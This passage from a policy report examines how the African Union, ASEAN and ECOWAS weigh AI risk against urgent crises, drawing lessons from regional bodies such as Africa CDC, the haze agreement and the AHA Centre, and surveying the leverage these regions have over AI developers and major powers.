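| – neutral | 1 | 2 |
| Concern conflict | 14 | 35 |

Even the two "risk" paragraphs in the ASEAN statement fit that label only loosely. In one, leaders connect AI with the need for safer online spaces for young people. In the other, they list AI's rapid advance among the challenges that culture and the arts can help the region meet. Three of the eight "tool" paragraphs are about small businesses, and the rest cover digital trade, research, health care and education. Leaders do not mention ASEAN AI Safe, although they had agreed to establish it only six months earlier.

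African leaders mostly welcomed AI projects and asked for more of them. They praised a US$1 billion programme from the United Arab Emirates to expand AI infrastructure and services in Africa, and created a yearly "AI for Africa" conference. They came closest to mentioning danger when they asked the AU Commission for a plan on AI and digital infrastructure "with appropriate safeguards".

Such a count measures what diplomats wrote down, which may differ from what leaders discussed. It also understates the AU's work on conflict, because the 33 decisions do not include one on the Peace and Security Council's annual report, which was on the summit's agenda. Another reader might classify a few of the AI paragraphs differently, but no reasonable reading would make AI the main concern of either text.

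### Do urgent crises crowd out AI risk?

Wars do not always push distant dangers off the agenda. The AU's decision on climate change alone has 39 paragraphs, more than the 35 on conflict in the whole sample. Climate change has a committee of African heads of state, large sums of money to negotiate over, and a yearly UN conference with a fixed date, which Ethiopia will host in 2027. Droughts and floods already make part of the danger visible. Frontier AI risk has hardly any of this. The new UN dialogue on AI gives governments a regular meeting, but no comparable fund to bargain for.

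The timing of AI decisions is further evidence that urgent crises do not always crowd out work on AI. ASEAN leaders adopted their declaration on the AI safety network on the same day in October 2025 that Thailand and Cambodia signed their joint declaration. ECOWAS held its Lagos meeting on digital technology the month after Touray spoke of a state of emergency. An organisation can evidently still adopt a text or hold a meeting during a crisis if officials have already prepared it.

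Scheduled diplomacy, as well as war, can delay other work. AU leaders had planned a special summit for 2025 on AIDS, maternal and child deaths and other health problems. The Commission could not hold it that December because of an "exceptionally congested" calendar, which included a summit with the European Union and a Pan-African Congress. Leaders then gave the Commission until 2027 to hold it. Work on AI could also be delayed in this way, even in a peaceful year.

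Crises do more damage after a text is adopted, when someone has to spend months working out the details, as the AU's conflict analysts found with their scenarios. ASEAN AI Safe might have started slowly for a similar reason, since Malaysia, as chair, was mediating between Thailand and Cambodia while it was also meant to be designing the network. But different ministries handled the two tasks, and the change of chair explains the delay at least as well.

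In the summit texts, AI risk gets little attention mainly because leaders focused on AI as a source of growth. They wrote far more about what AI could do for businesses, schools and hospitals than about what could go wrong. Peace in Sudan or Myanmar would free some time but would not by itself change this focus, because governments would still have to want to spend that time on AI safety.

### Can a crisis carry AI onto the agenda?

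Some crises involve AI directly, so leaders who are already paying attention to them might also consider AI. Scams seem the most likely to have this effect. Criminals can use AI to write convincing messages in languages they do not speak, or to imitate a relative's face on a video call. A minister who has heard from angry victims has a reason to ask what the next generation of models will be able to do.

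So far this has hardly happened at ASEAN summits. In the May statement, leaders discuss scams in four paragraphs and mention AI in none of them. The paragraph on guarding against disinformation does not mention AI either, although elsewhere the leaders welcome talks on how AI affects the media. The paragraphs on the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine do not mention AI in warfare.

War has put AI on the AU's agenda mostly as a tool for dealing with conflict. In February leaders asked the Commission to develop early-warning systems based on AI and space technology. The Peace and Security Council has also discussed AI as a weapon, but its communiqués still do not mention loss of human control.

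Responding to a crisis could still help governments prepare for frontier risks, even if they don't use that term. To fight scams, banks need to report suspicious transfers within minutes, and police in one country need a way to have money frozen in another. Banks could use the same contacts if AI agents ever began moving stolen money by themselves. Officials would only have to add a question about AI agents to the reporting form and include such a case in their exercises. ASEAN could start with the guide to anti-scam policies it is already preparing, which covers information sharing.

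This approach has limits. Anti-scam teams look for criminals, so they could miss an AI agent that has gone wrong by itself. Health and security officials handle biological weapons, and they have little to do with scams.

An AI disaster could also be large enough to become the urgent crisis itself. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that crises open a brief window for new policy, which people who already have a proposal can use. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably too remote from African and Southeast Asian voters to open one, but an attack that stopped payments in Manila or Lagos almost certainly would.

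Leaders would then want something to sign within days. If their officials had only a declaration on small businesses ready, leaders might copy another region's rules or ban a product that had nothing to do with the attack. A two-page protocol on reporting AI incidents and cutting payment links, drafted in a quiet month, would give them a better choice, and officials could prepare it without using summit time.

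### Should poor regions put present harms first?

Some people would say that African and Southeast Asian leaders have their priorities right. Malaria, which AU leaders in February called a leading cause of illness and death, kills hundreds of thousands of Africans every year, and foreign health aid is falling. AI also causes harm today, for example to Kenyan workers who have had to read and label violent material for foreign AI companies at low pay. On this view, a government's first duty is to people who are certainly suffering, and the rich countries and companies that build frontier AI should pay to make it safe.

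This argument is demanding, even on a rough calculation. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has estimated that the most effective malaria programmes save a life for around US$5,000. A small foresight unit might cost US$2 million a year, which could save about 400 people if spent on those programmes instead. To save as many lives on average, the unit would have to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that killed 400,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. No one has the evidence to say whether it would achieve that or have no effect.

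However, a regional secretariat that decided against the unit would probably spend the money on another conference or a building repair rather than on mosquito nets. The unit could be a better use of the money than either, even if it saved fewer than 400 lives a year.

The main reply is that poorer countries would be less able to cope if AI failed badly. If its payment system collapsed, Singapore could draw on its own specialists, large reserves and good contacts at the companies involved. Laos would have less of all three, and many of its people have no savings to live on until payments resumed. Poor countries also tend to get help last. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, while many people in rich countries were receiving a third dose. Rich countries may well bear most of the responsibility for dangerous AI, but poorer countries would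 still be exposed to the harm.

Half of all Africans are under about 20, so most victims of a disaster in 2040 would be people who are already alive, including many of the children whom malaria programmes protect today. It is therefore misleading to describe the competition between urgent crises and long-term risks as a choice between people alive now and future generations.

Some precautions help with both urgent crises and long-term technology risk, which reduces the competition between them. Shops that can take payments offline can keep selling food during a power cut or a cyberattack. Hospitals with paper records and spare generators can cope better with storms, computer faults and failed AI systems. Poor regions have good reason to start with these precautions, since they are worth having even if frontier AI never causes a disaster.

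Work that would help only against frontier risks, such as following research on whether people can still control the newest models, does compete with urgent crises for money. The case for funding it depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and whether a regional organisation could do anything about it. A sceptical finance minister could reasonably fund one analyst but not eight.

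## Earlier regional bodies for health, nuclear and environmental risks

The African Union and ASEAN have both created bodies to deal with rare or slow-building dangers, including epidemics, nuclear weapons, earthquakes and smoke from forest fires. The AU's disease agency opened three and a half years after leaders first discussed it, but ASEAN's haze centre is still not fully operating 24 years after governments agreed to create it.

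| | Africa CDC | African Commission on Nuclear Energy | AHA Centre (ASEAN) | ASEAN haze centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Epidemics | Nuclear weapons | Natural disasters | Smoke from forest fires |
| Trigger | Ebola, 2014–2016 | French nuclear tests in the Sahara from 1960 | Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Fires of 1997–98 |
| Legal basis | AU statute | Treaty | Treaty and founding agreement | Treaty and founding agreement (not in force) |
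| Proposal or treaty | July 2013 | April 1996 | July 2005 | June 2002 |
| Start of work | January 2017 | November 2010 | November 2011 | Not yet fully operating |
| Staff and money | A handful of staff at first, later hundreds; AU budget and large donors | Very small secretariat; contributions from treaty members | A few dozen staff; member contributions, Japan and other partners | Office provided by Indonesia; voluntary fund |

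### Africa CDC: a plan that was ready for Ebola

African leaders noted the need for a continental disease centre at a July 2013 summit in Abuja on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, according to the African Union's *Report of the Commission on the Establishment of the African Centre* (2015). The largest Ebola epidemic on record, which began in Guinea a few months later, made the plan urgent. The epidemic infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, according to IANPHI's *Africa CDC Launches to Close Dangerous Gaps in Africa's Public Health Systems*.

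In April 2015 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention promised technical expertise and advice for the planned Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), according to RAPS's *African Union, WHO Team Up to Launch African CDC*. Health ministers adopted the agency's statute that July and urged the AU to move quickly, the African Union reported. The AU Assembly adopted the statute on 31 January 2016, and Africa CDC opened on 31 January 2017.

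Africa CDC's statute entered into force as soon as the AU Assembly adopted it, according to the text published by Power Law Africa, so it avoided the wait for ratifications that delayed the Malabo Convention. The AU could do this because the statute mainly commits the Union to run an agency, whereas Malabo requires each state to pass laws. The Assembly could create an AI safety agency in the same way. That agency could test models and warn governments, but it could not require a bank in Lagos to report an incident.

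Africa CDC started with a few staff and a director, John Nkengasong, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It relied on five regional centres hosted by existing national institutes. Part of its money came from the AU's budget, according to Public Finance Focus' *Pan-African public health body launched to avert crises* (2017), but outside funding soon became far more important. In 2021 the Mastercard Foundation committed US$1.3 billion to a vaccination programme with Africa CDC, more than the AU's whole budget for 2026.

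In early 2022 AU leaders made Africa CDC an autonomous institution, a change that *Africa CDC highlights achievements on seventh anniversary* lists among the agency's milestones. Until then the agency had hired staff and bought supplies through the AU Commission, whose procedures were too slow for an epidemic. The agency's head can now also declare a continental health emergency.

Testing was probably Africa CDC's clearest success during the COVID-19 pandemic. In early February 2020 only two African countries, Senegal and South Africa, could test for the new virus. Africa CDC was three years old and had a small staff, but it trained laboratory workers and helped distribute test kits. Within a few months more than 40 countries could test, which was about as fast as the emergency required. The World Health Organization (WHO) also deserves credit, and many laboratories already had suitable machines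 for diagnosing HIV.

Securing vaccines was much harder than teaching a laboratory in Lomé to run a test, because the agency could not make a foreign company or government release doses that richer countries had already bought. The AU arranged in March 2021 to buy 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, but shipments began only in August.

Africa CDC faced the same limit with mpox. It declared a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared a global one. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where cases had been rising since 2023, received its first vaccines about three weeks later, from a manufacturer in Denmark.

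### Nuclear-weapon-free zones: what a region can forbid

France tested its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960, and four years later African leaders declared that the continent should be free of nuclear weapons. They could not finish a treaty while South Africa had a secret arsenal. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and governments signed the Pelindaba Treaty in Cairo in April 1996. The treaty needed 28 ratifications and entered into force in July 2009, 13 years after it was signed, which was longer than the Malabo Convention took.

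The treaty bars its members from making, acquiring, testing or hosting nuclear weapons. They must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The conference paper *African nuclear security and non‑proliferation landscape* notes that they must also apply the main global agreement on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, but finds that practice lags behind these commitments.

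More than 40 African states have joined the Treaty of Pelindaba, and none has nuclear weapons, which was the treaty's aim. But this is weak evidence that the treaty works, because South Africa had given up its bombs before anyone signed and hardly any other member had the means to build one. The treaty may be more useful later, if more African countries build nuclear power stations and one of them is tempted to develop weapons.

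Its supervisory body, the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, has had difficulties. Members elected the first commissioners in November 2010, and the secretariat was in Pretoria when its head, Baaliouamer, gave the *Opening Remarks* (2020) at a seminar on nuclear governance. In October 2024 the treaty's members expressed concern about "recent events and actions" that had harmed the commission's work, according to SAnews' *African countries reaffirm commitment to nuclear weapons treaty* (2024). They met again in Addis Ababa in June 2026 and gave Algeria a sixth consecutive term on the commission, according to *Algeria Re-elected for the Sixth Consecutive Term to the African Commission* (2026), published by Algeria's Atomic Energy Commission.

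The commission also promotes nuclear science for development, and in February 2026 it agreed to work on this with the AU and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, according to NEA (2026). Attempts to build a bomb are rare, so this work gives the commission a purpose between them, but it may also make the commission reluctant to criticise the governments whose nuclear programmes it is helping.

Southeast Asian governments brought their nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty into force faster than African governments did. They signed it in Bangkok in December 1995, and it took effect in March 1997. None of them had nuclear weapons or a serious plan to get them, so they gave up little by ratifying. Their foreign ministers supervise the treaty without a separate agency.

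Both regions also wanted the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) to promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against treaty members, and each treaty has a protocol for this purpose. Four of the five have ratified the African protocol, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. None of the five has signed the Southeast Asian protocol.

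The difference is largely about the sea. The Southeast Asian zone includes its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and some of these waters are in dispute. The protocol would also ban the use of nuclear weapons from inside the zone, which could restrict the routes of missile submarines. Several nuclear powers prepared to sign in 2012 but attached reservations, and ASEAN called off the ceremony. In May 2026 ASEAN leaders were still inviting them to sign without reservations and asking for written assurance in advance.

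A group of states can therefore forbid an activity on its own territory even if great powers object, but it can get a promise from those powers mainly when the promise requires little change from them. The same division would apply to AI. ASEAN's members could agree, without outside permission, never to let an AI system control a nuclear reactor without human supervision. An American or Chinese promise to stop training a certain kind of model would be harder to get, like the nuclear powers' missing signatures on the Bangkok Treaty's protocol.

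### The haze agreement: the main source joins late

In 1997 and 1998, fires in Indonesia covered much of Southeast Asia in smoke. Companies and farmers had drained peatland and burned forest to clear it for crops, and a severe drought helped the fires spread. ASEAN governments signed an agreement on transboundary haze in June 2002. It required members to prevent and monitor fires, respond to requests for information from affected neighbours and set up a coordinating centre. Because it needed only six ratifications, it entered into force in November 2003 without Indonesia's.

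For its first decade, the agreement bound the countries affected by the smoke but not Indonesia, the main source. Indonesian legislators worried about sovereignty and the plantation industry, and some pointed out that Malaysian and Singaporean companies owned many of the plantations. Parliament approved ratification in September 2014.

A year later Indonesia had one of its worst fire seasons. By the government's count, 2.6 million hectares burned in 2015, compared with 1.6 million in 2019 and 1.2 million in 2023. All three were dry years, so the decline suggests some progress. After 2015 Indonesia set up an agency to restore peatland and restricted new clearing, and these national measures explain the improvement at least as well as the ASEAN agreement does.

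The progress ended in 2026. Fires in Indonesia had burned 2.88 million hectares by the end of October, according to satellite analysis reported in The Straits Times' *Indonesia fires burned through nearly 2.9 million ha* (2026). This is the highest figure in the monitoring group's records, but the group used different images in 2015, so the two years are not directly comparable. A strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to Indonesia, made the season worse, but experts also blamed decades of deforestation and drained peat. Pollution sickened hundreds of thousands of people. Malaysia closed schools in several states, according to The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN to discuss tackling transboundary haze ahead of November summit* (2026).

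ASEAN's system for detecting fires works. Its specialised weather centre in Singapore tracks hotspots by satellite and shares the data. A Singaporean expert praised it in August but saw room for better coordination of firefighting plans, The Star reported. But when neighbours offered to help put the fires out, Indonesia turned them down. After a Malaysian offer, officials said the country was "still capable of handling the situation ourselves", according to New Vision's *Indonesia fires have burned 'nearly two million hectares'* (2026). Singapore got a similar answer, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026).

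In 2002, governments promised a centre to coordinate the control of haze pollution. ASEAN inaugurated it at a Jakarta summit in September 2023, according to ANTARA's *ASEAN inaugurates ACC THPC to combat haze pollution*. ANTARA's *RI pursuing transboundary haze control center plan* reports that fifteen months later Indonesia was still waiting for Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines to sign the founding agreement. Members finished signing in May 2025, and Indonesia's environment minister inaugurated the secretariat's office in April 2026, according to RRI's *Indonesia Inaugurates ASEAN ACC THPC Secretariat, Fosters Cross-Border Control* (2026).

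The founding agreement takes effect 60 days after the sixth ratification, and in mid-November ASEAN's register still listed it as not in force, according to EconoTimes' *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze* (2026). Malaysia's document reached the secretariat on 14 November, after the worst of the fires had passed. ASEAN AI Safe could face a similar delay if ministers treat its inauguration as the end of the work.

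ASEAN aims to be free of haze by 2030. Experts doubt it can meet that goal without stronger enforcement, according to CNA's *Malaysia wants ASEAN to rethink its haze pact* (2026).

### Why cautious states accepted the AHA Centre

The ASEAN Coordinating Centre for Humanitarian Assistance on disaster management (AHA Centre) is also based in Jakarta and has done much better. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed well over 200,000 people, most of them in Indonesia. Seven months later, ASEAN governments signed a binding agreement on disaster management, which entered into force in December 2009. In November 2011, foreign ministers signed the agreement establishing the centre.

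The same governments that object to interference in their affairs accepted the AHA Centre for several reasons, the most important being that foreign helpers can enter a country only if its government asks for them or accepts their offer. That government also directs their work there. The Centre gathers information, sends assessment teams and moves tents, generators and other supplies, but it cannot declare that a member has failed to look after its people.

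ASEAN was also less threatening to Myanmar's military government than Western states were. When Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar in May 2008, the government kept out many Western relief workers and would not accept aid from French or American warships, partly because it feared foreign intervention. ASEAN then led a joint arrangement with the government and the UN, which let in much more aid.

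Japan paid for a regional stockpile of relief goods, which opened in Malaysia in 2012, and ASEAN members contributed equally to the AHA Centre's running costs. Before Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in November 2013, the centre sent staff with satellite equipment to Tacloban. They helped officials communicate after the storm cut the city's telephone lines.

The AHA Centre responded to around 30 emergencies in its first ten years. That number is little evidence of whether it achieved its stated purpose of reducing losses and speeding up the response. National governments do most of the relief work, so the centre's contribution is hard to isolate. But members keep giving it more to do. In May 2026 ASEAN leaders praised its continuing aid deliveries in Myanmar, where diplomacy had made little progress. They also wanted a new framework with standby arrangements, emergency money and scientific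 triggers for action, which governments would agree on before a disaster.

Indonesia hosts both centres. It let the AHA Centre help coordinate foreign aid after the 2018 earthquake and tsunami in Sulawesi, but refused foreign firefighters in 2026. No one is to blame for an earthquake, and a president who accepts aid afterwards appears to be acting responsibly. Fires lead people to ask who drained the peat, who issued the permits and which companies profited, and foreign crews would see the answers for themselves.

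Governments might welcome outside help with an AI failure or keep quiet about it. If AI agents from abroad attacked Thai banks, Thailand would probably welcome help, as it would after a flood. If a Thai ministry had installed an agent without proper checks and the agent shut down a hospital network, officials would have the same reasons to stay silent as a government with burning plantations. An AI centre would therefore get better cooperation at first if it dealt with attacks and left blame to national regulators.

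### Conditions for building lasting capacity

Four or five cases cannot prove what makes a regional body succeed, but they do show that neither a recent disaster nor a willing host is enough. A recent disaster was important for Africa CDC and the AHA Centre because it made leaders hurry. The haze agreement also followed a disaster, and new ones have occurred every few years, yet its centre is still unfinished. Indonesia has been willing to host that centre for years, and South Africa has hosted the nuclear commission without making it strong.

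The more successful bodies share two features that the weaker ones lack. First, they ask little of the government with the most to lose. A country that reports an outbreak may face travel bans, but it also receives tests and medicine, whereas Indonesia would have had to restrain a profitable industry for its neighbours' benefit. Second, they have regular work, because Africa has outbreaks and Southeast Asia has floods every year. Staff can practise on small emergencies before a large one, and ministers are reminded why they fund the bodies.

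| Condition | Strongest example | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A recent disaster | Ebola | Not in either region |
| A plan ready beforehand | Africa CDC, discussed before Ebola | Partly: declarations and proposals, few operating rules |
| A founding donor | Japan's stockpile for the AHA Centre | Offers of help for ASEAN; no equivalent for the AU |
| A technical task | Laboratory tests | Yes, for testing and incident reports |
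| A willing host | Indonesia | Malaysia for ASEAN AI Safe; none settled for an AU agency |
| Little cost to the state causing harm | Disaster relief | Depends on who is at fault |
| Regular work | Outbreaks and floods | Yes, if the body handles minor failures and attacks |

AI does better on this list than one might expect for a danger that has not yet caused a disaster in either region. Regular work is probably the most useful feature for officials to copy. A body that dealt only with loss of control over frontier AI might resemble the nuclear commission, with an important purpose but few occasions to act on it. If it also handled faulty chatbots in tax offices and AI-assisted attacks on banks, it would have cases every week and staff who knew the regulators in each capital.

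Disaster officials have begun to take an interest in AI, though as a tool. On 17 November 2026, ASEAN and India agreed to promote its responsible use in assessing risks, giving early warnings and coordinating relief. They will also train officials together, including through AHA Centre programmes (IANS, *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management*, 2026). The courses could include an exercise in which the AI system fails during a flood, and adding it would cost very little.

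A disaster can help a regional body get funding, but nobody should hope for one. Africa CDC fits Kingdon's argument that advocates benefit from having a proposal ready before an opportunity arises. The agency had already been proposed when Ebola broke out, so its supporters could ask for it to be set up faster instead of having to argue that it was needed.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

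AI changes faster than the risks these bodies handle. If governments had begun planning an AI agency on the day of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, it would open in January 2030 if it took as long as Africa CDC, and in late 2032 if it took as long as the AHA Centre. Smoke in 2032 will be much like smoke in 2002, and laboratories have used the same basic method to detect viruses for decades, but a test of what an AI model can do may be out of date within months. An AI agency would need a mandate that does not mention particular kinds of system, and freedom to change its tests without ministers' approval.

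AI warnings require no warehouses or aircraft, and a small team that already had the right contacts could start sending useful ones within weeks. Formal agreements take years, so a secretariat would do well to start informally and complete the legal work later.

Regional bodies would also have difficulty getting evidence about AI models, because foreign developers hold most of it. By contrast, local doctors can send samples of a new virus from African patients to an African laboratory, and satellites can detect fires in Indonesia without the government's consent. The regional nuclear treaties solved a similar problem by relying on inspectors from the IAEA, which has a legal right to enter its members' declared nuclear sites, but no international body has that right for AI laboratories.

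Africa CDC could detect mpox but had to wait for a foreign manufacturer to supply the vaccine. Similarly, a regional AI team might discover that a model could help someone break into power stations, but only the model's developer could change it or withdraw it everywhere. The team could still tell the region's power companies to disconnect the model, just as health officials can isolate patients before a vaccine arrives.

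Singapore's haze law offers a partial way around the problem of foreign ownership. On 4 November 2026 Singapore's parliament raised the maximum fine for companies linked to transboundary haze to S$20 million and added curbs on their business dealings, according to CNA's *Parliament passes tougher haze law, raising maximum fine to S$20 million* (2026). CNA's *ASEAN chief highlights unusually extensive haze talks* (2026) reports that ASEAN leaders discussed how to deal with such companies at their summit later that month. Singapore doesn't need Indonesia's consent for a national law, but the law depends on the companies having money, customers or partners in Singapore. Plantation firms often have these ties and large AI developers may too, though a fine of S$20 million would matter far less to the AI developers.

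## Influence over AI developers, major powers and global talks

A law like Singapore's would give a region only limited influence over AI developers. The most capable models come from the United States and China, whose governments have far more power over the developers than ASEAN or the African Union does. In July 2026 two coalitions of campaign groups claimed that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control "over 90 % of global AI data centre capacity", according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The share depends on what counts as AI capacity.

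How much influence a region needs depends on what it asks for. ECOWAS might, for example, ask an American developer to test a model's safeguards in Hausa before Nigerian and Ghanaian banks let the model control payments. It would have some chance of success, because the company would need some Hausa speakers and a few weeks, and the testing would make its product easier to sell. ECOWAS would have almost no chance of persuading the same company to delay a model worldwide, because the company might lose billions of dollars and its lead over competitors.

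### Means of influence

Regional organisations could try to influence developers in at least seven ways, but they appear to have used few of them on AI.

| Means | What an organisation could do under its present powers | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | ECOWAS could restrict untested AI agents by regulation; the AU and ASEAN could agree on grounds for national bans | National bans only |
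| Public contracts | Publish standard clauses for buying AI | AU strategy recommends procurement standards; no common clauses known |
| Data centres | Agree on minimum conditions for permits | None known on AI safety |
| Minerals | Coordinate members' export terms | National export controls, aimed at revenue and jobs |
| Language data | License shared collections in return for test results | None known |
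| Incident reports | Pool the reports that members choose to share | ASEAN shares warnings of cyber threats; no AI equivalent known |
| Votes | Agree on a position before UN meetings | African consultation before the Geneva dialogue |

National governments have already used market access against an AI company. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. All three restored access within about a month, after xAI tightened its restrictions or promised to. Britain, the EU and California were also pressing xAI, so the bans were at most part of the reason for its response. The three governments imposed the bans within about a week of one another, without any decision by ASEAN.

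Countries with large markets usually have more influence over technology companies. Indonesia, with about 280 million people, kept Apple's iPhone 16 off sale from late 2024 until the company agreed to invest more in the country. A company could more easily ignore Laos, which has fewer than 8 million. ASEAN could help its smaller members by having all members agree in advance when they would suspend a product together.

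ECOWAS could go further with a binding regulation that stops banks from giving an AI agent control of payments until the developer has published safety tests in the main local languages. The developer might leave the region rather than comply. In 2025 Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria because of a dispute over fines, even though Nigeria is by far the largest market in the region.

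**Public contracts** carry less risk, because a ministry that refuses to buy a product does not stop anyone else from using it. The eight countries that share the West African franc have had common directives on public procurement since 2005. ECOWAS could adopt a similar directive for buying AI, with clauses on safety tests, failure reports and the right to move data to another supplier.

ASEAN would have to rely on voluntary clauses. It already has model clauses for contracts covering cross-border transfers of personal data, and in January 2026 ASEAN's digital ministers were still promoting their adoption. Model clauses for buying AI would be easy to write, but would influence a large developer only if several governments insisted on them.

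Southeast Asia lacks frontier AI developers, but its data centres may give it some influence over them. Baharudin reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, expects the region's data-centre capacity to triple between 2025 and 2030. Some of that capacity is already used for frontier development. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use advanced American chips. A host government could require data-centre operators to report very large training runs and to keep a tested way of disconnecting the machines.

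A country that sets conditions on data centres alone might only send the investment to a neighbour. When Singapore paused approvals for new data centres between 2019 and 2022, much of the construction went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Common conditions would prevent this within ASEAN. Governments would also need to put the conditions in the original permit, because an operator could challenge any added later.

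Mineral exports give African and Southeast Asian countries limited leverage over AI developers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, and the price rose sharply after it restricted exports in 2025. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to make companies build smelters there. But cobalt and nickel go mainly into batteries and steel, so withholding them would hurt carmakers long before it affected an AI developer. China also refines many of the minerals that chipmakers need. A regional organisation could include AI safety in a wider minerals agreement, although its members' finance ministers would probably give priority to securing factories.

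**Language data** could help regional organisations obtain the Hausa test from developers. Developers have plenty of English text but much less recorded speech in African and Southeast Asian languages. A regional organisation could pay for speech collections and license them to companies that agreed to publish safety results for the same language. Developers could instead hire speakers themselves, so the licence would have to be cheap and easy to accept.

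**Incident reports** shared through a regional office would give regulators better evidence. If banks in five countries reported the same fault in an AI system, the developer could not plausibly blame one careless customer, and the office would know which questions to ask. This influence does not depend on a large market, and members could start by sharing reports voluntarily.

At the UN, a region's votes matter more than the size of its economy. The 54 AU members that belong to the UN and the eleven ASEAN states hold 65 of its 193 votes. If every country voted, those 65 would be just enough to block a General Assembly decision that required a two-thirds majority. In practice, they rarely vote as a bloc. When the Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, 28 African states supported the resolution, 17 abstained, one voted against and eight did not vote. Even if the two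 regions voted together, any resolution they helped pass would not bind AI developers.

### The African Union and Google

The AU Commission has dealt directly with at least one frontier developer. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Google in Addis Ababa on 17 February 2026. The African Union (2026) lists five priorities for the partnership: AI and cloud infrastructure; skills; research and education; start-ups and small businesses; and policy, governance and responsible AI.

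Alongside the memorandum, Google announced that it would offer AI training for African public officials, that it aimed to train three million students and teachers by 2030, and that it would give free access to its AI products Gemini Pro and NotebookLM, which now support languages such as Amharic. The announcement does not mention a sum of money, safety testing, incident reports or help with investigating a failure.

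The agreement gives the AU training and tools that it could not easily pay for, and gives Google future customers and closer ties to the officials who will write AI rules and choose suppliers. A teacher in Addis Ababa may benefit a great deal from a free product in Amharic. But students and civil servants who learn on one company's tools are likely to keep using them, so the partnership could deepen the dependence that the AU's own strategy warns about. Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner who signed the agreement, cited that strategy at the ceremony, and the AU presents the agreement as a way to build "sovereign digital capacity".

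The governance priority leaves room for safety work. Google already tests its models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. The AU could ask for a yearly briefing on the results, tests of the safeguards in Amharic, Swahili and Hausa, and a named engineer to call in an emergency. Google could easily grant these requests, and the AU would need little more than the time of someone able to follow up on the answers.

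### ASEAN's partners

ASEAN's eleven dialogue partners include the United States, China, Russia, Japan and the European Union (ASEAN, 2026). Several of them want to cooperate on AI.

China's offer to ASEAN concentrates on industry. In January 2026 ASEAN's digital ministers noted that the China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center and a digital academy had been set up. They also endorsed an action plan with China for 2026 to 2030 and a work plan for 2026 covering "policy and strategy alignment", infrastructure, open-source technology, and digital security and trust. Their statement does not describe the centre's budget or activities, but the centre's name suggests a focus on adoption of AI.

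China gains customers for its AI models and equipment, and perhaps neighbours with similar rules. China and ASEAN are also writing a guide comparing their model clauses for data transfers, which would make it easier for Chinese companies to work in the region.

Open-source technology could also help with safety. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur could test one without the developer's permission, and the developer could not later take it away. But criminals can download the same model and remove its safeguards.

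Japan has agreed in writing to more AI safety work with ASEAN than any other partner has. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (15 January 2026) commits the two sides to work together on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods. It also commits them to compare ASEAN's guide to generative AI with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on under Japan's chairmanship in 2023. The statement names two programmes, one on governance and safety testing and one to train people through the ASEAN AI Safe network. According to ASEAN, its secretary-general, Kao, had proposed to Japan that they work through the network.

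But the statement gives no budget or deadlines, and much of it concerns adoption, skills and data centres. Both sides also had reasons beyond safety. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* describes cooperation with ASEAN as integral to the AI plan that Japan's cabinet released in December 2025. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (2026) reports Japanese minister Yoshimasa Hayashi as saying that many ASEAN countries wanted AI that reflected their languages and a foundation that "avoids excessive reliance on foreign systems". Working with Japan gives ASEAN countries more suppliers, but they still rely on foreign systems.

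Japan went further at the Manila summit on 17 November, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described a new AI partnership with ASEAN. EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) calls it the Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. Takaichi said that AI's rapid progress was creating new vulnerabilities and that Japan and ASEAN would look for solutions to urgent problems.

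Those remarks come from a summary by the Japanese prime minister's office, which is the basis of the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026). The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered minerals, trade, the South China Sea, North Korea and Myanmar. In the summary, ASEAN leaders praised by name an older programme for developing AI together, along with student exchanges and a digital infrastructure plan, but not the new partnership. They may have had little time to consider it, though its omission fits the emphasis on growth in ASEAN's own summit texts.

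The day before, Australia had announced a digital package intended to reduce technical and regulatory barriers to digital trade, develop AI safety standards and train workers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said little about how Australia would pay for it or carry it out, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

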